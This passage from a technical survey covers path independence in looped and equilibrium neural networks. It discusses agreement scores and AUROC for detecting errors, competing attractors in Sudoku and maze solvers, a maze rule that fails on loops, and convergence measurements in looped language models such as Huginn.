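| 0.90 | 30 of 800 (3.8%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 770 of 830 (92.8%) |
| 0.99 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 700 of 740 (94.6%) |

A higher threshold catches more errors but also rejects more right answers. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Even the highest threshold in the table misses 40 wrong answers, on which the runs agreed almost perfectly.

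The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The example has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. If answers in the same row count as ties, the right answer scores higher in the equivalent of 139,550 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87.

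The same method can show what the score adds to a check for divergence. Suppose the 120 inputs in the bottom row are exactly the ones on which the run diverged. A tester could flag them from the ordinary run, which would catch 110 of the 200 errors with 10 false alarms. On the other 880 inputs, the score's AUROC is only 0.73, compared with about 0.5 if the score did nothing beyond detecting divergence. The overall AUROC of 0.87 is higher partly because it includes errors that the divergence check would have caught.

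Accuracy on the inputs kept also depends on how often the network is wrong overall. Suppose a better network gives 980 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the threshold of 0.90 has the same rates of false alarms and misses as before. The threshold would flag about 37 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false. Accuracy on the inputs kept would be 99.4% instead of 92.8%, but most of that difference comes from the network, not the alarm. The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right or wrong.

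A fair test of an alarm needs enough errors to estimate the miss rate precisely. With 20 wrong answers, each one changes the miss rate by five percentage points. Networks that are almost always right, like the maze networks in the table of residuals, are therefore poor test cases. The threshold should also be chosen on different inputs from those used to evaluate it. This is harder than usual because the alarm is meant for problems harder than those in training, and a threshold that works at 32 bits may not work at 256.

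Anil and colleagues show the per-input results only as plots, without a threshold, error rates or an AUROC. Knutson and colleagues followed a single run per input, as did Krishna and colleagues, so neither group's data can be used to measure agreement between starts.

Zhang and colleagues report AUROC values for the AA score, but for ranking networks instead of answers. In the comparison of random seeds mentioned earlier, which had 16 networks in each of three groups, they measured each network's AA score on sequences no longer than those in training. They then tested whether the score could identify the networks in the more accurate half of their group on longer sequences. The AUROC was 0.60 and 0.65 in two groups. In the third it was 0.14, which means that the better networks usually had lower scores. These values do not show whether the score predicts correctness on single inputs, because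 a network's average score, high or low, does not determine whether its scores are higher on the inputs it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

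## Networks with several attractors for one input: Sudoku and maze solvers

In the prefix-sum networks, runs that settled almost always reached the same end state. But some Sudoku and maze solvers from 2025 and 2026 can settle on the right answer from one start and on a wrong answer from another, even on the same puzzle. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of a single attractor. They ask whether the attractors decode to correct answers and how easily runs reach the correct ones.

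### The solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), published in 2025, has 27 million parameters. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes how it works. Its state has two parts, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. A low-level module updates z_L several times, using the input and z_H each time, and then a high-level module updates z_H once, using z_L. After a few of these cycles, a readout turns z_H into a completed grid, and a learned halting score determines whether the network stops or continues from its current state. This whole sequence is one round, which corresponds to one iteration of the learned step, and the network can run for up to 16 rounds.

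The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, keeps both states but updates them with a single small network. The Sudoku version has 5 million parameters. Its two layers run 21 times per iteration, so 16 iterations amount to 672 layers. HRM and TRM normally start every run from the same fixed state. Huang and colleagues' Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) has the same architecture as TRM but differs in its training and use of restarts.

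### Rival attractors on one puzzle

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's state as it worked on Sudoku-Extreme, where it solves 55% of the puzzles. Some runs found the answer within a few iterations. Others stayed near one point for a long time and then jumped to the right answer. Failed runs either wandered or settled on a wrong answer.

Ren and Liu took one puzzle that HRM had solved after a long delay and ran HRM on it from many starting points on a plane through the state space. Runs that started near the correct end point reached it in one or two iterations. Runs that started near a wrong point stayed there for many iterations, and some were still there when the run ended, so HRM's answer to this puzzle depended on where it started. Other runs did leave, which suggests that some of these wrong points are not true attractors. They could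 be saddles like those Lai and colleagues found, where a run stays for a while and then moves away.

Ren and Liu also counted rule conflicts, one for every extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box. The wrong point had fewer conflicts than the states around it. On the straight line from there to the correct point, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. A process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at such a point, although Ren and Liu caution that it is too early to say HRM works this way.

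HRM can also reach a correct answer and fail to keep it. When a puzzle was missing a single row or cell, HRM's answer was stable only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to training on very hard puzzles alone. After they added partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

In a maze test similar to the AA score's borrowed starts, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one part of HRM's state partway through a run with the same part from a different maze. Replacing the high-level state, z_H, made little difference unless they did it at the last iteration. Replacing the low-level state, z_L, at the fifth iteration or later lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Many runs failed to recover even when the swap came at the fifth iteration, with 11 iterations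 left. Within its usual run length, HRM can evidently discard a foreign high-level state but often not a foreign low-level one. Longer runs would be needed to show whether it eventually discards the low-level state too.

### Four cases

Huang and colleagues used 512 random starts and 256 Sudoku puzzles to map where runs end, and distinguished four cases. They did not measure agreement separately for each case, but the last column of the table follows from their descriptions.

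| Attractors for the input | What helps | What restarts would do |
|---|---|---|
| None is correct | Neither longer runs nor restarts | Agree on a wrong answer, or settle on several |
| Correct and wrong ones coexist | Restarts | Settle on different answers |
| A correct one with a narrow or weak basin | Restarts, and longer runs once inside the basin | A few settle on the right answer, most do not |
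| A correct one with a broad basin | Longer runs | Nearly all reach the right answer |

Full agreement can therefore mean either that the network has no correct attractor or that it has a broad correct one. Disagreement is also ambiguous, but the residuals help interpret it. If runs end with tiny residuals but different answers, the network has competing attractors. If the state is still changing in most runs, the right answer may only be hard to reach.

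Restarts help most when the correct basin is small. With 128 restarts, at least one run will almost certainly land in a basin that contains only 5% of starting points. But each run needs enough iterations to settle. On Sudoku, Huang and colleagues found that restarts became useful only when each run had at least about four.

### Failures that settle and failures that keep moving

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, measured how often wrong answers are stable. They gave one trained TRM an average of thousands of iterations per Sudoku puzzle and examined the 4,320 puzzles it still failed. On 4,073, the state was still moving irregularly. On 239, it had almost stopped at a wrong answer, changing by at most 2.5 millionths of its length per iteration for 16 iterations in a row. Two runs were cycling, and six fit none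 of these patterns.

A residual check would therefore have flagged about 94% of these failures without any restarts. However, these failures remained after a very long search, so the proportions may differ after the usual 16 iterations. A residual check would also flag some correct answers, because they come from states that keep moving.

Shi and colleagues added random disturbances to the final state of each of the 239 stationary failures, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the state's length, and ran 64 more iterations. Every run ended with the same wrong answer as before, and no correct grid appeared along the way. After the largest disturbances, however, only 6.8% of runs returned close to the original state. The others may have been converging slowly, or they may have reached different states that decode to the same grid. A test of path independence could therefore find different end states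 here even though the answers agree perfectly.

Disturbing the usual *starting* state worked better and led to correct answers on some of the same puzzles. A tester who disturbs only the end state could therefore miss competing attractors.

Shi and colleagues found clearer evidence of competing attractors when they added one correct digit to a failed puzzle and ran the modified puzzle from both the old wrong state and the usual start. In 422 of 602 trials, the run from the old wrong state stayed at the wrong answer, while the run from the usual start settled on the correct one. Both runs used the same parameters and input, so the different answers were due to the starting state alone. Both end points appeared to be locally stable, with estimated spectral radii below 1.

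These states were only approximately fixed, but Shi and colleagues also trained smaller networks on 4 by 4 Sudoku and proved by computer that these have wrong attractors that are exactly fixed. As the input changes continuously, such an attractor can meet an unstable fixed point, and both disappear. In the tanh(2z + x) network, for example, the negative attractor and the unstable fixed point approach each other as x rises from 0.2. They meet near z = −0.71 when x is about 0.53 and disappear, leaving only the positive attractor.

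### Training with random starts and noise

Huang and colleagues changed TRM's training to make correct attractors easier to reach. Their procedure for each training puzzle is as follows:

1. Draw z_L and z_H from Gaussian noise instead of using a fixed start.
2. Run one iteration, which consists of many small updates. Each update replaces z with z + 0.95(f(x, z) − z) + 0.01ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The state moves 95% of the way to its usual next value and also receives a small random push.
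3. Decode the answer, compare it with the solution, and adjust the parameters.
4. Continue from the current state with the adjusted parameters, for up to 16 iterations or until the halting score is high enough.

As in the prefix-sum experiments, random starts train the network to answer correctly from every start. The random pushes are meant to stop runs from settling too early on a wrong answer, but they are probably too weak to dislodge a run from a strong attractor. In the tanh network on input 0.2, pushes of this size would spread the state by only about 0.01 around the attractor at −0.930, and the edge of the basin is 0.73 away. The pushes are more likely to help where a wrong attractor is weak, or by changing what the network learns.

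Lai and colleagues saw wrong attractors disappear while training a looped transformer to solve systems of eight linear equations modulo 3. Early in training, the network had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong ones lost their stability and became saddles, runs began to converge on the true solution, and accuracy rose abruptly.

Lai and colleagues also mapped starting points for EqR on Sudoku. Their statistics exclude every map in which fewer than 90% of starting points reached the network's final solution, so these maps can't show how many wrong attractors remained after training.

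### Accuracy and the path-independence gap

Huang and colleagues measure how much a network's accuracy depends on its starting point with the path-independence gap, Δ_PI, which compares accuracy over many restarts (128 here) with accuracy in a single run. The table lists the gap beside single-run accuracy. All runs had 16 iterations. For Sudoku, they measured the gap on a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles.

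| Training | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) | Maze accuracy (%) | Maze gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start (TRM) | 84.8 | 3.58 | 44.9 | 28.60 |
| Random starts | 86.0 | 0.10 | 68.6 | 3.73 |
| Random starts and noise (EqR) | 86.4 | 0.13 | 82.2 | 1.33 |

Random starts narrowed the gap and raised accuracy on both tasks, as expected under the Path Independence Hypothesis. But the change in the gap was a poor predictor of how much accuracy improved. On Sudoku, the gap almost vanished, while accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Adding noise widened the gap very slightly and raised accuracy by another 0.4 points, but both changes are too small to interpret. Accuracy typically varies by about half a point between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The evidence for the combined effect of random starts and noise is stronger, with average accuracy over five seeds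 rising from 84.3% to 86.2%.

The improvement on mazes is much larger, but it comes from a small network with a quarter of the usual width and one layer instead of two. Huang and colleagues chose this size because larger networks were nearly perfect, which would have hidden any differences. Shi and colleagues trained three TRMs with the official settings on the same maze set, and these solved between 99.8% and 100% of the test mazes. Random starts are therefore not necessary for this task, though they help a network that would otherwise be too small.

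### How the gap can be near zero when the start still matters

With 64 iterations, EqR solved 93.0% of Sudoku puzzles in a single run and 99.8% with selection among 128 restarts. At least 6.8% of the puzzles therefore had one start that led to failure and another that led to success. A gap of 0.13 points seems to suggest that such puzzles are rare. This discrepancy may be partly because Huang and colleagues measured the gap at 16 iterations instead of 64, but the definition also matters.

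Let A_B(x) be the share of B restarts that solve puzzle x, and let A₁(x) be 1 or 0 according to whether a single run solves it. The published definition is

Δ_PI(B) = average over x of | A_B(x) − A₁(x) |.

Suppose a network always solves 860 of 1,000 puzzles and solves each of the other 140 from half of all starts. A single run then solves about 930. On each of the 140 puzzles, A_B is about 0.5 and A₁ is 0 or 1, so they differ by about 0.5. Averaged over all 1,000 puzzles, the gap is 7 points. Taken literally, the formula therefore detects this kind of start-dependence.

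The gap is much smaller if the network only rarely solves the puzzles in question. For a puzzle that the network solves from a share p of starts, the expected difference is about 2p(1 − p), which is only 0.02 when p is 1%. On the 2,048-puzzle sample, restarts raised accuracy at 64 iterations from 90.9% to 97.9%. If the network solved each difficult puzzle from about 1% of starts, that rise would be compatible with a gap of only 0.2 points.

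A near-zero gap would be much less surprising if the calculation averaged over puzzles before taking the difference, because runs that solve a puzzle would offset runs that fail it. In the example, average accuracy is about 93% for both one run and 128 runs, so the gap would be close to zero. If both averages came from random starts, the expected difference would be zero for any network, however strongly its answers depended on the start.

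Averaging first would also make the large gaps of the fixed-start networks easy to interpret, if their single run used the usual start. The maze gap of 28.60 points would then mostly be accuracy lost by starting from an unfamiliar point. But this reading doesn't fit the maze gap of 3.73 points with random starts, because chance differences between runs on 1,000 mazes should typically be no more than about 1.5 points.

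Under either reading, the gap measures how much accuracy changes with the starting point, so two restarts that settle on different wrong answers count as agreeing. A more informative summary would be the share of puzzles that some restarts solve and others don't.

### Choosing among restarts

Restarts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a right answer without access to the solution. Huang and colleagues compare two rules for picking it. Majority vote returns the complete grid that occurs most often. The lowest-residual rule averages each run's residual over its last three iterations and returns the answer of the run with the smallest average.

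For ordinary TRM, the lowest-residual rule can do worse than majority vote. Suppose six of ten restarts settle on the right answer with residuals near 0.01, one settles on a wrong answer with a residual of 0.005, and three keep moving. Majority vote returns the right answer, but the lowest-residual rule returns the wrong one. More restarts can make this error more likely. If a wrong basin contains 2% of starts, the chance that at least one run lands in it is 18% with ten restarts and 92% with 128.

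Among runs that have settled, the residual mostly reflects how strongly the end point attracts nearby states, which need not depend on whether the answer is correct. In Shi and colleagues' estimates for TRM, the median spectral radius was 0.919 at the 239 wrong end points and 0.918 at correct end points for many of the same puzzles. Not all of these estimates had converged, but they give no sign that correct end points are more stable than wrong ones.

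Huang and colleagues found that when networks were trained with random starts, and especially with noise as well, the lowest-residual rule was more accurate than majority vote and needed fewer restarts. This is probably because fewer runs settle on wrong answers after such training, so settling is a sign that the answer is right. For example, if two of ten restarts settle on the right answer and the other eight keep changing, the rule picks one of the two, but the vote could fail if three of the eight happened to end on the same wrong grid.

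Shi and colleagues tested how far this extends beyond Sudoku. They trained EqR on six tasks with three seeds each and selected answers either with EqR's own rule or with a checker that accepts any valid solution. With the checker, EqR succeeds whenever at least one restart finds a solution. Maze-Hard is the older maze set, and its mazes often have several shortest paths. The last four tasks are other grid puzzles.

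| Task | Accuracy with a checker (%) | Accuracy with EqR's own rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Maze-Hard | 95.0 | 87.4 |
| Light-Up | 91.4 | 80.2 |
| Nurikabe | 77.1 | 57.7 |
| Tapa | 26.7 | 17.4 |
| Heyawake | 31.6 | 18.8 |

On Sudoku, EqR's rule selected almost every right answer that the restarts produced. On Nurikabe, a restart had found a valid solution to about one puzzle in five for which the rule returned a wrong answer. Random starts and noise don't guarantee that the most settled run is right, so a developer would have to check this for each new task.

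Ren and Liu used majority vote with HRM but varied the inputs and parameters between runs rather than the starting point, so their results do not measure path independence. They relabelled the digits to create nine equivalent versions of each puzzle and translated the answers back, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting across ten checkpoints from the same training run gave 64.2%, and combining both methods gave 85.4%. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data as well raised accuracy to 96.9%. Only runs that had halted could vote, so the method combined agreement with a learned signal that the run had finished. The results show that agreement can identify right answers even when a single run is wrong almost half the time.

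## When a network settles firmly on a wrong answer

Restarts exposed many of the Sudoku solvers' mistakes because different starting states led to different answers. Restarts can't expose a mistake if every start leads to the same wrong answer. This could easily happen on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, where a network may apply a rule that no longer fits. Knutson and colleagues tested the same networks on mazes that were only larger and on mazes with unfamiliar features.

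### Three ways to change a maze

The two networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, had trained only on 9 by 9 mazes without loops, each with its start in a dead end. Knutson and colleagues varied three features:

1. The size, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99.
2. The start cell. Instead of always choosing a dead end, they picked the start at random from all cells except the goal and its neighbours.
3. The number of loops. Their generator first builds a maze with exactly one route between any two cells, then removes each remaining wall with probability p. Every wall it removes creates a loop. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 removable walls, so p = 0.2 adds about three loops on average.

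An answer counted as correct if it was a valid path of minimal length.

| Test mazes | DT-Net accuracy | PI-Net accuracy | Effect of more iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1.00 at every size | near 1.00 up to 59 by 59, then lower | usually helps, never harms |
| 9 by 9, any start cell | 0.72 | 0.94 | does not restore accuracy |
| With loops | falls steeply as p rises | almost the same as DT-Net | none beyond 30 iterations |

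Extra iterations helped only with the larger mazes, which need more steps of the same rule.

The errors with open starts seem to be local. They often occurred in the start cell or right beside it, although some answers were missing large parts of the path. Accuracy was lower when the start cell had more open neighbours, but the share of failures hardly changed with maze size. Some of the randomly chosen starts were still dead ends, which both networks handled perfectly at this size. Their accuracy on the unfamiliar starts must therefore have been below 0.72 and 0.94.

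The ranking of the two networks also depended on the test, with DT-Net better on very large mazes and PI-Net better with open starts. A single score for each network, measured on the training mazes, could rank them in only one order, so that order would be wrong for one of these tests.

### A rule that works only without loops

Knutson and colleagues explain the failures on loops by comparing DT-Net with dead-end filling, a simple method for solving mazes. The method repeatedly fills in every open cell that has only one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal, until none remain. In a maze without loops, only the path from start to goal stays open. But every cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills them and the loop stays in the answer.

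Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes with various numbers of loops. DT-Net's output matched the result on 98.8% of them, including mazes where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer. The matches on wrong answers are stronger evidence that the two work the same way, because any two methods that solve a maze without loops must give the same path.

They suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a goal that just happened to coincide with the intended one in training. Removing all dead ends and finding the shortest path are the same task on every maze DT-Net trained on, so the network could not have learned from that data which one its designers wanted.

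Dead-end filling does not explain all of the results. It works from any start cell, yet DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9 by 9 mazes with random starts. DT-Net has evidently learned a similar method that relies on the start being a dead end. PI-Net matches dead-end filling less closely than DT-Net does. Its answers usually resembled those of dead-end filling, but they had segments missing when mazes were large or had many loops. Matching outputs also don't prove that a network goes through the same intermediate steps.

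### How such a rule can be path independent

Dead-end filling starts with all corridors open, and in its simplest form it can't recover from a bad initial state. If every cell except the start and goal is already filled, the method has nothing left to fill and never finds the path. DT-Net's resemblance to it is therefore weak evidence about whether DT-Net is path independent.

A small change gives a rule that produces the same answers from every starting state. At every step, each open cell sends a yes or no signal to each of its open neighbours. It sends a neighbour a yes if it is the start or the goal, or if it has just received a yes from any *other* neighbour. The readout marks the start, the goal and every cell that receives a yes from at least two neighbours.

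In a maze without loops, a yes signal from one side means that the start or goal lies in that direction. A cell between them receives a yes from two sides, while a cell in a side branch receives only one. False signals in the starting state disappear because the last cell of a dead end has no other neighbour whose yes it could pass on. Its signal is correct after one step, the next cell's after two, and so on. Every starting state therefore leads to the correct path, and larger mazes only need more steps.

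In a maze with loops, signals from the start and goal travel round each loop in both directions. Every cell on the loop ends up receiving a yes signal from two sides, whatever the initial signals, so the readout marks the whole loop. The rule is path independent on every maze in which all open cells connect, and it solves mazes of any size without loops, but it settles on a wrong answer whenever there is a loop. Its AA score would be 1 in all of these cases. A network that learned this rule would satisfy the Path Independence Hypothesis, but an AA score of 1 wouldn't guarantee a correct answer on an unfamiliar kind of input.

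### Training on mazes with loops

If the networks could learn the wrong rule from their training mazes, adding loops to those mazes should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with six values of p, from 0 to 0.99. They used DT-Net's design, and they replaced PI-Net with a simpler equilibrium model called IT-Net because PI-Net's original training code was difficult to adapt. They also trained an ordinary network with 30 different layers for comparison.

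Overall test accuracy jumped between p = 0 and p = 0.01, especially for DT-Net, even though only about 15% of 9 by 9 mazes contain a loop at p = 0.01. Knutson and colleagues interpret the jump as a possible switch to a different kind of method that can handle loops.

However, as p increased, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those in training, and their answers became harder to match with any known algorithm. The DT-Net version trained only on loop-free mazes solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly, but the more broadly trained versions did not. This may be because dead-end filling needs only local information, while finding the shortest of several routes requires comparing their lengths, which is harder to learn in a way that works for mazes of every size.

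DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well despite their different designs and training methods, so the variety of the training mazes seems to have mattered more than the choice of network. But the reported computing time corresponds to only one training run per design and value of p. Networks trained with different seeds can vary considerably, so small differences in results between neighbouring values of p are weak evidence that p made the difference.

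### Did every start lead to the same wrong answer?

The maze study comes close to showing that a network can be path independent and still wrong, but it ran each maze from only one starting state. PI-Net's errors on large mazes without loops show that a run can settle on a wrong answer, but they don't show whether runs from other starting states would reach the same one. These errors are unlikely to come from stopping too early, because PI-Net's accuracy was the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000.

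Less is known about the mazes with loops. DT-Net's answers stopped changing after 30 iterations, but its state may have kept changing, as it does in its two-point cycles on ordinary mazes. Knutson and colleagues did not measure convergence or swap starting states on the mazes with loops. All the starts might lead to the same wrong answer, or some might lead to the right one, in which case the AA score would be low and restarts would help. PI-Net was trained with random starts and varying depths, which makes a single wrong answer more plausible for it but doesn't establish it.

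Anil and colleagues don't fill this gap either, because their unfamiliar prefix sums and mazes differed from the training data only in size.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A tester could take 1,000 mazes of 9 by 9 with random start cells and run both networks on each maze, once from the usual initial state and ten times from end states reached on other mazes. At the accuracies above, DT-Net would make about 280 errors and PI-Net about 60, enough to estimate the share of errors with high scores to within about 6 percentage points for DT-Net and 13 for PI-Net. The comparison of end states would have to allow for DT-Net's two-point cycles.

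The same test on mazes with loops should hold maze size and the number of loops fixed. Otherwise the score might appear to detect errors when it only detects loops. Detecting loops would still be useful, because a low average score on a new kind of maze would warn the user that the network is unreliable there. If right and wrong answers had equally high scores, the check would fail on the inputs where users most need it.

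### Networks that agree by construction

For some networks, we can tell without an experiment that the score will be uninformative. Winston and Kolter, in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020), restrict the network's weights so that every input has exactly one fixed point. Revay, Wang and Manchester use contraction for a similar purpose in *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020).

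*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives a simple contraction condition for looped transformers. Each step feeds αz + βx into a stack of layers, where z is the state, x is the input, and α and β are fixed weights. If the stack stretches distances by at most a factor of λ, the whole step multiplies the distance between two states by at most αλ. The step is therefore a contraction for every input whenever αλ is below 1.

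If such a network runs for enough iterations and its end state is not zero, its AA score is 1 on every input. Right and wrong answers then get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either every answer or none. The residual doesn't separate them in the long run either, because each step also multiplies it by at most αλ. Short runs might still produce different scores, but these would reflect how quickly each input converges, not how many end states it has.

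The guarantee can even remove a useful warning. In the prefix-sum networks, low scores mostly came from runs that diverged, and those runs mostly gave wrong answers. A contractive network can't diverge, so it would settle on something even for a string it hasn't learned to solve, and a wrong answer would look just like a right one. Training that makes a network more path independent can have the same effect to a lesser degree, because when fewer inputs have low scores, the score is less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

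Contraction may still make a network more accurate or easier to train. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) compares recurrent networks with and without limits on how far the step can stretch distances, on 33 by 33 mazes and chess puzzles. It also applies the networks with these limits to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Finding the best tour is NP-hard, so the goal is only a short one. If a network's step is a contraction, it returns the same tour from every start, whether that tour is 1% or 30% longer than the best.

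A constant function is the extreme case. If the answer is "yes" for 70% of inputs, a network that always settles on "yes" is 70% accurate and has a score of 1 on every input, including the 30% it gets wrong. Comparing end states across different inputs would detect this failure, because they would all be identical, but would miss the maze rule above, whose wrong answers vary with the maze.

### Right answers with low scores

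The score can also be low when the answer is right, for instance because the readout ignores the part of the state that differs. Suppose the state has two numbers, a and b. Each step replaces a with (a + x)/2 and b with tanh(2b), and the readout returns only a. The answer converges to x from every start, but b ends near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on its initial sign. For x = 0.1, two end states with opposite signs of b have a cosine of about −0.98, which is almost the worst possible score, even though both give the right answer.

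This can happen in real networks because, as Knutson and colleagues note, ordinary training doesn't favour any one of the many states that decode to the same solution. Comparing the decoded answers as well as the states would prevent this kind of false alarm.

Checking whether runs agree would not help when the task has several right answers. If both signs were acceptable, the tanh(2z) network would be right from every start except 0, but its runs would still disagree about half the time. In one maze with loops, IT-Net found a path that differed from the reference path, but both had length 9 and count as correct under Knutson and colleagues' rule. A network that returned one path from half of its starts and the other from the rest would be perfectly accurate but have a low path-independence score.

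When a problem has more than one solution, a network could be highly path dependent and still always be right, and some users may want its restarts to disagree. *Multi-Attractor GNNs* (2026) studies such problems using networks that pass messages along the edges of a graph. Restarts of a contractive network can never produce a second solution, and the paper contrasts this with an ideal network that always ends at a valid solution and has some chance of reaching each one.

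Training also suffers when an input has several valid answers but the data contain only one of them. Huang and colleagues found this in Maze-1k, the older maze set that the previous section called Maze-Hard. Most of its mazes have several shortest paths, and the average shortest path is about 114 steps long. The number of shortest paths grows quickly in open areas. An empty six-by-six block of cells has 252 between opposite corners.

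Training penalises a network for every cell that differs from the listed path, even if the network's own path is just as short. Suppose three equally short routes lead round an obstacle and the listed one is effectively random. The best prediction for a cell on only one route is a one-in-three chance of being on the path, so the readout leaves it unmarked. If all three routes have such cells, the decoded path has a gap. A path independent network could settle on this compromise from every starting state, giving it a perfect path independence score and an invalid path. A network with a separate attractor for each route would have a low score but give valid answers.

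Huang and colleagues report that training on Maze-1k stayed unstable even after extensive tuning, and that running the trained networks for longer left accuracy flat or slightly reduced it. They say random starts and noise can be counterproductive, because strengthening one valid attractor may weaken another. On Maze-Unique, where every maze has one shortest path, accuracy improved with more iterations. They caution against directly comparing accuracy on the two datasets, since the networks also differed in size and setup.

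The scoring may have been part of the problem, since it counts a valid alternative to the listed path as an error. If a maze has four equally short routes and the listed one is chosen at random, a network that always returns a valid route scores only 25%. Shi and colleagues got high accuracy on this set with a checker, which suggests that networks can learn to find valid paths there. But neither a match with the listed path nor agreement between starts is a fair test of whether a network has learned to do so.

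## Looped language models: what has been measured

There is much less evidence about path independence in language models than in puzzle solvers. Geiping and colleagues plotted a few of Huginn's runs from different starting states and found that they reached similar end states. Other researchers have measured whether single runs settle, which doesn't show whether runs from different starting states settle in the same place. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of whether reaching the same end state from different starting states predicts correct answers in a language model.

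### Huginn from several starting states

Huginn processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two ordinary layers encode the tokens, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token. The state has 5,280 numbers for every token in the text. In training, all these numbers start as Gaussian noise. The model also uses input injection.

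The training loss measures only how well Huginn predicts the next token after the last iteration. It doesn't directly reward the model for converging or for reaching the same end state from different starting points.

To check for path independence, Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn from up to five starting states and followed a few tokens in three prompts: a school mathematics question, a question about Goethe's *Faust* and an unsafe request. For each token, all the runs quickly reached the same fixed point or the same cycle, which they call an orbit. They also describe tokens whose state drifts steadily in one direction, and say this happens from every starting state.

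These plots are good evidence that path independence can emerge in a language model of this size, but they don't show how common it is. Geiping and colleagues report no AA score for them and don't relate agreement to correct answers. The plots show at most the 40 directions in which the states vary most, so a small difference in another direction might not appear. The starting states were presumably noise like that used in training, which is a less demanding test than starting from another input's end state.

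*LoopCD* (2026), which proposes a different way to choose Huginn's output tokens, ran the model with four random seeds. The states took different paths even when Huginn always chose the most likely token. But the paper reports only accuracy averaged over the seeds, which doesn't show whether Huginn solved the same questions each time. Comparing the answers question by question would show this. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) examines whether Huginn's states follow different patterns on the way to right and wrong answers, but that comparison does not test whether runs from different starts agree either.

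### Cycles through the layers

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured convergence in four models on 256 school mathematics questions, each followed by its solution. They ran each model for 128 iterations and measured how far the earlier states were from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model settled quickly. The fourth model, Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of 24 layers, kept drifting.

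They also recorded the state after every layer inside the repeated block. In the models that settled, each layer's output approached its own fixed point, so every pass through the block eventually produced the same sequence of states. For example, a block with two layers, z → z − 6 and z → −z/2, replaces z with 3 − z/2 on each full pass, which converges to 2 from any starting point. The state after the first layer converges to −4, so the state ends up alternating between −4 and 2 within the block.

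The learned step is the whole block, and a full pass leaves the state at 2 unchanged, so this alternation is not a limit cycle in the sense used so far. But if a tester compared one run's state after the first layer with another's after the second, their cosine would be −1 even though both runs had reached the same fixed point. Both states must come from the same layer, and the residual must cover a full pass.

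Huginn's orbits are true limit cycles, since the state changes from one full pass to the next, but they are rare. Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the test set and found that about 0.02% did not settle. With the long introductory instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token.

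However, their definition of settling was loose. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state on 90% of the iterations examined. This allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees between the two states, so cycles as small as those in the maze networks would count as fixed points. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact percentages depend heavily on these thresholds, which they chose by eye.

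A simple check for convergence would mislead in two of their cases. In some untrained models without input injection, the cosine similarity with the final state was high only because the state kept growing, so each iteration changed its direction less. In Ouro, the change from one iteration to the next (the residual) became small even though the state never settled, so a low residual would not show that it had reached a fixed point. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … behaves similarly, since its steps shrink to zero while the total grows without limit.

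The usual AA test also can't be used on Ouro, because the model has no input injection and starting it from another input's state would replace the question. Adding injection might not be enough to make Ouro settle, since Blayney and colleagues found that untrained models with its normalisation arrangement were unstable even with injection.

Huang, Shi and colleagues found that adding injection to a looped model with a fixed start raised its score on a varied set of reasoning tasks by 6.6 points but lowered its score on competition mathematics by 3.6 points.

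### When each token settles

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a much smaller model with a design like Huginn's. It has 57 million parameters but uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 135 million. Logan trained it with random starting points and a random number of loops, typically around eight.

After each loop, Logan measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those from the previous loop. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the table, a token counts as still changing if the divergence exceeds 0.001.

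| Loop | Mean KL divergence from the previous loop | Tokens still changing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 0.0037 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 0.0014 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10.0% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

Logan says the median token settles by about loop six. This fits the table, because a token that barely changes at loop seven already had nearly the same output at loop six. About one token in ten was still changing at loop eight.

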